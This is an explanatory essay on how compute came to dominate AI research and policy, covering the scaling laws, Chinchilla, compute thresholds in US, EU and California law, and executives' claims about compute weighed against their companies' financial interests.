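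The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved into designing neural networks and preparing their training data. The image-labelling networks that Sutton admired were convolutional, which means people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this would need vastly more computation. People also chose each network's structure and labelled its training images. The networks still lacked abilities built into human vision. One mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign, an error no person would make because stop signs are red.

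Brooks's other objections were about resources. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks, and Moore's law was slowing down. A self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. He wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution requires, including people and electricity.

Brooks was right about who could pay, and universities have largely stopped competing to train leading models. But he called this "not a sustainable model" for progress, and companies have sustained it for seven years. His point about convolution has also held up poorly, because in 2020 researchers at Google showed that a transformer without most of that built-in structure could match the best convolutional networks if it trained on enough images. His point about ingenuity holds up better, because people designed the transformer.

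### The scaling laws

Sutton and Brooks offered no measurements. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published some in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many transformers, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded how the error changed with model size, compute and the amount of training text.

The error they measured is called the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If it gave the token that did come next a probability of *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. A perfect prediction would score zero. When the researchers divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss *L* followed a simple formula:

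*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *C* is the compute and *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67, and the probability the model typically gives to the right token would rise from 5% to 6.9%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

Despite these steeply diminishing returns, the paper encouraged developers to spend more because its results were so regular. The curve showed no sign of levelling off over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer could train some small models, extend the line and estimate how good a large one would be before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the network's shape, such as its depth or width, made little difference within broad limits. This was the strongest evidence yet for Sutton's view,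 although the comparison covered only variations on one design.

The formula predicts loss, however, and doesn't show when a model will be able to do things people pay for, such as translating a letter or writing a working program. A few months later, OpenAI tested whether a much larger model would gain such abilities. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt.

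### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text, since both use compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger when compute grew tenfold. Developers followed this advice, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter.

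In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a poor use of compute. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much text. Their results implied a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They thought the earlier study had gone wrong partly because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers normally lower it gradually towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of different lengths. This made the short runs look worse than necessary and hid how much a small model could gain from extra data.

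DeepMind's formula separates the two sources of error:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The 1.69, which has no equivalent in the 2020 formula, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next.

To test the result, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with about the same amount of compute. Applying the formula to both models shows the source of Gopher's disadvantage.

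| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.993 | 1.936 |

Chinchilla did better in practice as well. On a broad multiple-choice exam it scored 67.5%, against 60% for Gopher.

The correction did little to weaken the case for compute, even though it showed that developers had been wasting a good deal of it. A better split between model size and data meant that each FLOP achieved more, and the loss still fell steadily as compute grew. The correction did increase the demand for data. If text has to grow as fast as models do, developers may run short of good text before they run short of chips.

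Chinchilla's ratio also leaves out the cost of using the model after training. A small model is cheaper to run, so a developer that expects many users may do better to train a small one on much more data than the ratio recommends. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model of 2024, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio.

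### Compute after pretraining

The scaling laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A shortage of text might have slowed demand for compute if pretraining had remained the only large use, but developers found other uses.

One was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a maths problem or programming task many times, software checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of working that succeeded. Most of the compute goes into producing the attempts. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained this way to reason at length before it answers, and reported that its accuracy rose steadily with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A chart reproduced by IAPS shows the same pattern for maths competition questions. When xAI released Grok 4 the following year, it said it had run reinforcement learning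 "at pretraining scale".

OpenAI also found that o1 became more accurate when it had longer to reason, which shifted part of the compute from training to answering each user's question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats longer reasoning as a separate way to improve a model after training. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer uses about 50 times as much compute as it would for the answer alone.

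Serving users also takes compute. Google said in May 2025 that its products and services were processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier, and by October the figure was 1.3 quadrillion. Google doesn't say how large the models are, but if they averaged 100 billion parameters, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, October's total would take 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Two months at that rate would equal the compute used to train Grok 4.

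*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. Sutskever had dismissed the value of running many experiments in 2017, so OpenAI's practice has moved away from his theory on this point. IAPS cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. More efficient methods, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, have so far mostly led developers to train larger models and serve more people.

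Demand from the leading developers is now growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the compute used for leading training runs has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At those rates, the largest runs would take up twice as big a share of new chips every year. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world total because they started with a small share of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Once they hold most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry adds more, and the industry is already spending close to $1 trillion a year.

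## How did governments come to adopt the idea?

Governments treated fast computers as strategic goods for decades before the AI boom. During the Cold War, American physicists turned to computer simulations because nuclear tests were dangerous and increasingly taboo, according to a history of US technology policy from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. The United States and its allies limited exports of fast computers to keep them from the Soviet Union.

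### Supercomputers before the AI boom

By the 1990s, American export rules limited computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1995, a civilian buyer in Russia or China could buy a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. By 2002, the government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. In 1999, Apple advertised a desktop Mac as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon.

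Rivalry with Japan brought AI into computing policy. In the early 1980s the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI and logic programming, which alarmed many in Congress more than anything the communist states were doing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used that alarm to win approval for its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had returned from a visit to Japan convinced that the Japanese were far behind. He later admitted that DARPA had still "trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies".

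In 1981 the Defense Science Board, a panel of civilian experts that advises the Pentagon, ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to transform defence in the 1990s, and concluded that a lack of computing power was the main obstacle to its progress. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the initiative over the next decade. It gave nearly half the research money to companies, hoping to create an "industrial base for artificial intelligence". Neither the American nor the Japanese programme achieved its larger aims. Both relied heavily on hand-written rules and logic, the approach Sutton later criticised, so faster machines helped less than the planners had hoped.

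In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from supplying processors to upgrade China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The Commerce Department said it believed China was using its Tianhe computers for nuclear weapons work. The following year China unveiled a faster supercomputer with Chinese processors. In July 2015 President Obama launched the National Strategic Computing Initiative by executive order. It aimed for a machine capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second, about a hundred times the speed of leading American systems. The order dealt mainly with scientific simulation and the analysis of large datasets.

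In most of these cases officials wanted computers for a known job, such as designing warheads or breaking codes. The scaling laws gave them a reason to want compute in general. If models improve predictably with compute, a state can expect an advantage from having more of it, even if nobody yet knows what the models will be good for. National laboratories ran the supercomputers that mattered most to defence officials, but companies own most of the largest AI clusters, so a government that wanted to influence AI through hardware now had to deal with a commercial market.

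### Hardware as a lever

Two White House reports on AI in 2016 barely covered the market for computing hardware. One listed more powerful computers among three causes of recent progress, and the other called for faster chips. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) objected that such accounts treated hardware only as a trigger for progress and ignored who made it, where they made it, and who could get it.

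Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, also directed a Harvard–MIT programme on AI ethics that received funding from the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation. He argued that hardware offered governments a "tangible point of control" because its production was more centralised and easier to monitor than that of software and data. Governments could use export controls, subsidise domestic chipmaking, secure access to computing for companies and public bodies, or set standards for chips. He expected competition over semiconductors to make AI a flashpoint between the United States and China.

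Hwang also thought compute would become more valuable because it could replace data. A program that learns a game by playing against itself needs no records of human games, and a robot can practise in a simulation. A company with a lot of compute could therefore enter an industry even if the established firms held all the data. He expected this to favour companies like Google and Facebook.

Hwang warned that controlling hardware might not remain an effective way to influence AI. Researchers might find ways to learn from far fewer examples, and anxiety about access to chips could push them to look. So far, better methods have mostly led developers to train larger models, as the previous section described, but Hwang was right that the case for controlling hardware depends on how people build AI at the time.

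### The triad and the people who carried it

By 2020 Hwang was a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the think tank that did most to bring the idea to Washington. A single foundation, Open Philanthropy, paid for CSET's launch. The foundation's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a five-year, $55 million grant made in January 2019. Two more grants in 2021 took the total to about $102 million. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence services' research agency.

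Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor on CSET's founding team, reduced AI to a "triad" of data, algorithms and computing power. CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* summarizes the idea for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

In a Foreign Affairs essay in the summer of 2020, Buchanan complained that policymakers gave data and algorithms enormous attention but treated compute as "a boring commodity, unworthy of serious attention". People compared data to oil, he wrote, and China was doing well in both data and algorithms. Advanced computing power was where one country could put pressure on another. He used "commodity" dismissively, to mean something people take for granted because they can always buy more, much as Carr had described computing in 2003.

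The triad is a simple teaching device and doesn't show which of its three parts matters most. Buchanan based his case for compute on other evidence. He said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the scaling laws paper and GPT-3, both from 2020, had convinced him and others about to join the Biden administration.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, was moving in the same direction. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Matheny was a commissioner while he ran CSET. Other commissioners worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell cloud computing. The commission's final report, in March 2021, urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and give researchers a shared computing resource.

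Some of these people then took government jobs. Matheny held three White House posts at once, covering national security and technology, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024). Buchanan joined the National Security Council and later became the White House special adviser on AI. He names Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins as the other members of a small group that arrived in 2021 convinced that compute was important. Chhabra and Khan had also worked at CSET, and McGuire had been on the commission's staff. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire recalled the administration's theory that "the scaling laws were going to hold".

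The group spent 2021 and 2022 persuading the rest of the government, which led to the chip export controls of October 2022. Buchanan says that their hypotheses were sound but that they couldn't prove them at the time. An official once told him that he had "worked out the theory", but that the government was concerned with practice. The administration justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, as earlier governments had when they restricted supercomputers. Its public case therefore didn't depend on the forecast about AI that had motivated the policy's designers.

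This account comes largely from the participants and leaves out a good deal. The AI Now Institute history attributes politicians' renewed interest in semiconductors to the chip shortages of 2020, and treats the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, as a continuation of older industrial policy. Buchanan himself describes the act as a supply-chain measure that would make sense even to someone who doubted AI would become important. The influence of the small group from CSET and the commission can explain why AI chips became a target, but Congress had other reasons to fund factories.

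The outcome is also odd given the concerns of CSET's founding funder, Open Philanthropy. It wanted officials to be well informed, but it could not choose what they would do with the information. In 2019 it worried that policymakers were too focused on technological superiority and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. By September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was calling for as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Buchanan describes his own view as "maximalist".

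In 2022, Matheny became head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon. Chhabra has since joined Anthropic, and discusses the competition with China in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

### Compute for researchers and national plans

A second group cared more about access to computing power than about China. Universities could no longer afford the experiments that companies ran, and many professors had left for industry. In 2020 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) campaigned for a national research cloud, and in January 2021 a new law set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Fei-Fei Li, HAI's co-director, joined the task force.

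The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, opened a pilot in January 2024 without that money. The pilot relied on existing agency budgets and on contributions from companies whose dominance had prompted the plan, such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

Sastry and colleagues describe two options for such schemes: a government can give researchers credits to spend with existing cloud companies, or it can build its own machines. Credits are quick to introduce and need no new institution, but the money strengthens the largest providers. Building machines avoids that problem, but the government has to learn to run them. The choice is hardest for countries other than the United States and China, because credits may make them more dependent on foreign companies.

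The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set up a task force to help governments find out how much compute they had and needed. Keith Strier, a vice president at Nvidia, led it. In the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, Strier and the economist Saurabh Mishra wrote that no government leader could say how much AI compute their country had, how this compared with other countries, or whether it was enough.

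Mishra and Strier examined forty national AI plans. The average plan ran to 23,202 words, of which 269, or 1.2%, were about compute. They compared this to a national transport strategy that devoted less than 2% of its recommendations to roads, bridges and highways. The count shows that governments were paying little attention to compute, but not that they needed more of it, since they may have had good reasons to give more space to schools or regulation. Strier's employer also stood to sell chips if governments bought more compute.

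The article recommended that each government write a compute plan covering capacity, effectiveness and resilience, possibly with a strategic reserve. It included effectiveness because hardware does little for a country without people who can use it. The OECD has since given governments similar advice, asking them to take stock of existing capacity, consider who will need access, and ensure their strategies protect national sovereignty. Measurement has progressed more slowly, and as the figures for China showed, even the largest countries' shares are still rough estimates.

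### Why compute looked governable

In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues made the fullest case for using compute to govern AI. They credited Hwang as one of the first to see this possibility. Five of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI and four at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that, like CSET, has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. The rest came mainly from universities and included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. The authors didn't all agree with every claim, and they differed over which of the policies they described were desirable.

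Their argument rests on four properties of compute.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. Amazon, for example, announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking. A building that uses that much power is hard to hide, although someone could put one underground, and even when a building is visible, satellite images don't reveal what the computers inside are doing.

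Compute is excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip doing one customer's work also can't do another's at the same time. Algorithms are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking. The talent of a research team is harder to measure. Training runs are also harder to quantify than hardware because, as the paper acknowledges, developers have no fully standard way to add up the compute used in training.

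Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain, so a government that can influence ASML, TSMC or Nvidia doesn't have to find every buyer. It can also leave most of the computer industry alone, because AI chips for data centres made up, by one estimate, less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

The paper argues that these properties could let a government see who is building advanced AI, steer compute towards useful projects, and enforce rules. Some of its examples are modest, such as requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers. Others would change the chips themselves. Manufacturers could limit how many chips can work together, or build in a digital licence that a regulator has to renew. A large training run might require approval from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons require more than one person to unlock them. The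 paper calls these hardware ideas speculative and unproven.

They also concede other problems. If a regulator can disable a chip, so can a hacker or an abusive government. Reporting rules could expose trade secrets, and central control of compute could concentrate power. Countries that lose access to chips will smuggle them or build their own supply chains, as China had already done with supercomputers after 2015. Small models can also be dangerous. Researchers had stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with a single GPU and $200.

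The most important concession is that reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so a regulator can keep monitoring the leading developers. That answer works if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but control over compute only delays the spread of a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen.

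### Training compute becomes a legal unit

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. At the rental prices in the earlier worked example, a training run of that size would cost about $175 million. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because of fears that they could help design weapons. *Politico* reported that RAND, by then under Matheny, had played a key part in drafting the order.

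Companies also had to report any data centre with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough connections between its chips. At 40% of its top speed, such a cluster would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting a training run.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is not so dangerous. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold, which matters because developers can use a large model to train a smaller one that is nearly as capable with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Technological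 Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, points out that developers may not avoid the rules this way, since the Act also allows regulators to use benchmarks and other technical evidence.

Lawmakers liked compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. An amount of compute is also much easier to write into a law than a description of dangerous abilities.

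### Hooker's objection

The best-known critic of these thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether there is any point at which more compute changes a model's risk. She concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, and nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale.

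A compute threshold would not distinguish Gopher from Chinchilla, because they took about the same amount of compute to train, although Chinchilla was clearly more capable. Hooker also pointed out that no model in use at the time met the American criteria, so regulators were preparing for hypothetical future risks rather than checking existing systems.

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from her employer, Cohere, added that the rules could draw safety researchers away from present harms. It suggested thresholds that change over time, other measures alongside compute, and a clearer method for counting FLOP. Cohere had a commercial interest in how governments regulated AI, but a high threshold would not have applied to it at first, because it trained smaller models than its largest rivals.

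Supporters of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, start from the worry that more capable models may have "unexpected dangerous capabilities not yet observed in existing models". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies to critics that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear there first. On this view, regulators should use the threshold only to choose which models to examine, and then test those models to find out whether they are dangerous.

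That answers Hooker's complaint about future risks well, since the American threshold was meant to cover models that didn't yet exist. A year after she wrote, Grok 4 exceeded it fivefold. But it doesn't answer her point that the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A dangerous ability that first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP would then need only about 10²⁵ two years later, and other developers could reach it without crossing the American threshold. If a government lowers the threshold to cover them, it also covers many harmless models. Officials had the same problem with MTOPS in the 1990s, when they had to keep raising the limit to avoid controlling ordinary office computers.

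OpenAI's o1, released two months after Hooker's essay, created another problem for thresholds on training compute, because they don't count the compute a model spends on longer reasoning. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Dean Ball called the American threshold a "plausible first draft" for getting the largest developers to talk to the government, but doubted that it would work for anything more demanding. He pointed to o1 and to methods that spread training across many sites, which would make large runs harder to spot. Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025.

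Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before any company had released a model publicly known to exceed 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules the previous September but never finalized them. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 did not restore the requirement.

The unit survived in other laws.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
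|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, security and incident reports | Duties began August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Public safety information and incident reports | Took effect January 2026 |

California's law counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training. This addresses part of the shift since 2023, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions. The law also places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so compute alone no longer determines who has to meet them.

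Europe's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is already less selective than it was. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold as technology improves.

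## What have industry leaders said about compute, and what did they stand to gain?

While lawmakers were adding compute to their rules, executives were telling investors and governments how scarce it was. Nearly all the best-known statements come from people whose companies sell compute, buy it, or compete with companies that have more of it.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Claim | What the speaker's company could gain |
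|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Podcast listeners | Compute will be "the currency of the future" | Investment in chips, power and data centres |
| May 2024 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Shareholders | Data centres are becoming "AI factories" | Chip sales |
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Readers of the Chinese business press | Chip bans are a bigger problem than money | Better chips |
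| September 2025 | Altman | Readers of his blog | A factory should turn out a gigawatt of AI infrastructure a week | Financing |
| Autumn 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Podcast listeners | Power is scarcer than chips | Faster grid connections and patient shareholders |
| January 2026 | Huang | Davos | AI is a stack of five layers, with energy at the bottom | Spending on every layer |
| January 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Davos | Selling advanced chips to China is a serious mistake | Weaker Chinese competitors |
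| 2026 | Altman | Podcast listeners | OpenAI plans to add a gigawatt a week | Capital, and suppliers willing to expand |

### Altman's trillions

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about expanding the world's chipmaking capacity. The expansion might cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion, while the whole semiconductor industry was selling about $530 billion of chips a year. Huang, speaking in Dubai a few days later, doubted that anyone needed so much investment. He said chips would keep getting faster, so buyers would need fewer of them than a simple projection implied. Although Huang sells chips, he had a commercial reason to discourage the plan, because it would have made OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia.

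Altman responded to the report in March. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he denied ever saying that OpenAI was raising $7 trillion and explained an online joke about wanting $8 trillion as a response to misinformation. He did not deny wanting far more chips, and said compute would be "the currency of the future" and "maybe the most precious commodity in the world".

Altman had an economic argument for this. Most people own one phone, so a manufacturer that made ten times as many couldn't sell them. Compute is more like energy, because the amount people use depends on its price. If it were cheap, Altman would have AI reading his email all day, and if it were expensive, he might use it only to try to cure cancer. The argument is better than the slogan, but it means nobody can say how much compute the world needs without naming a price.

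Altman called energy the hardest part of the problem and said Helion was doing the best work on nuclear fusion. He was Helion's chairman at the time and had invested $375 million in it.

In September 2025, Altman's *Abundant Intelligence* proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that if compute were limited, people would have to choose between them. "No one wants to make that choice," he wrote, "so let's go build." He gave no calculation for either project. The choice is also less stark than it sounds, because the same data centres could work on one project and then the other.

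The post was partly an appeal for money. Altman called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue" and promised news about financing. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* connected the post to Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI, which the companies had announced the day before.

A month later Altman said on a livestream that OpenAI was "not committed to this yet", according to Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*. The company then had commitments of about $1.4 trillion for about 30 gigawatts, or $47 billion per gigawatt, and he hoped to cut that to about $20 billion. A gigawatt a week would cost $2.4 trillion a year at $47 billion per gigawatt. At $20 billion it would cost $1 trillion a year, slightly more than the whole world is spending on data centres in 2026.

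By 2026, the show notes for Altman's interview on Invest Like the Best described the gigawatt a week as a plan. OpenAI's spending forecast is much smaller. *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, an article by 鲍 and 张 on a Chinese financial news site, relays American press reports that OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, up from an earlier $600 billion. At $47 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 16 gigawatts, or four months of output from Altman's factory. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar sounded closer to the forecast than the plan, writing that the objective "is not to build the most infrastructure" and that the company would add capacity "against credible demand".

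### Chips or power?

Huang's favourite phrase is "AI factory". In Nvidia's results statement of May 2024, he said that companies and countries were building these factories to produce "a new commodity: artificial intelligence". The phrase encourages buyers to think of a data centre as a source of income rather than a cost to keep down. On that view, an expensive chip is worth buying if it produces enough.

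At Davos in January 2026, Huang described AI as a five-layer cake: energy, chips, infrastructure such as cloud data centres, models, and applications. He called the construction under way the largest infrastructure build-out in human history and urged every country to have its own AI. His description of the industry is fair, but it also serves Nvidia's commercial interests, because growth in infrastructure, models or applications increases chip sales, and more energy lets customers switch on the chips they have bought.

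Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast recorded with Altman in autumn 2025 that his problem was a lack of power and of finished buildings close to it, and that he might end up with "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Altman also treated energy as the binding constraint that October, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Microsoft wants faster grid connections, and a power shortage is a more comfortable explanation for unmet demand than bad planning. But Nadella's statement is more believable than most because he was also admitting that Microsoft might be left with expensive equipment it couldn't use, which shareholders don't like to hear.

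Liang Wenfeng's claim about compute is even more believable. Liang founded the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and paid for it with profits from his hedge fund. In July 2024 he told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that he had no plans to raise money in the short term, because the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. He had no chips to sell and wasn't looking for investors. But he did want the chips, and a Chinese founder who blames an American embargo gets a sympathetic hearing at home.

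In January 2025 investors learned how little compute DeepSeek had used to train a competitive model, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Nadella wrote online that greater efficiency would make people use AI more, turning it into "a commodity we just can't get enough of". A few weeks later Huang said models that reason at length needed a hundred times more computation than the industry had expected a year before. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important.

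All three concluded that the news supported what their companies were already doing. The growth in use since then has mostly supported Nadella and Huang. Still, the theory that demand for chips rises whether models are efficient or not is convenient for people who sell chips or have already bought them.

### Whose money is at risk?

America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Podcast Digest's *OpenAI Misses Targets, Codex vs Claude, Elon vs Sam Trial*, a summary of an investors' podcast, gives a higher total of $725 billion, with $200 billion from Amazon, $190 billion each from Microsoft and Google, and $145 billion from Meta. These companies have large profits from other businesses and could have given the money to shareholders instead, so their spending is strong evidence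 that they expect enough demand to justify it. They could be wrong, as telephone companies were when they laid too much cable in the late 1990s.

Nvidia receives much of this money. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to the Xinhua news agency, and $65.3 billion of that was profit. Nvidia therefore gains from a shortage whether or not its customers earn back what they spend.

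OpenAI is relying mostly on other people's money to act on what it has said about compute. *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described a shift from building data centres to renting them. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November it agreed to take 457 megawatts of AMD chips for six years from a smaller cloud company (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). It has also promised to spend $138 billion with Amazon over eight years and another $250 billion with Microsoft, but has not said when the Microsoft money will be due.

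These contracts also put suppliers at risk. 鲍 and 张 note that most of the 6 gigawatts OpenAI has ordered from Oracle is still under development. Oracle has $638 billion in contracted future revenue, but it is spending much more cash than it takes in and plans to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. MBI Deep Dives warned in *Sam Altman's Explanation* that a badly wrong demand forecast could destroy value across the whole AI trade.

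Sellers also finance some of the demand. The Decoder reports that critics complain Nvidia invests in companies like OpenAI on condition that they spend the money on Nvidia hardware. The money returns to Nvidia as revenue, and stock markets value a dollar of revenue at several dollars. Telecom equipment makers similarly financed their own customers in the 1990s, although AI companies already have more real sales than many of those customers did.

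Anthropic's finances are easier to examine because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a different kind of evidence from a podcast because American law makes a company liable to investors for false statements in it. Even so, press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion when chip leases are included. The headline of Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a figure in between. An amended filing in November listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

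About half of that $900.9 billion is due after 2030, but $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Without further growth, the next year's commitments would slightly exceed its revenue. Anthropic can sustain that for a while because it had $131 billion on hand.

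Anthropic's customers have made no similar promise. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. At a *New York Times* conference in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic has to order capacity years before it knows what that capacity will earn. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, but the prospectus states, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

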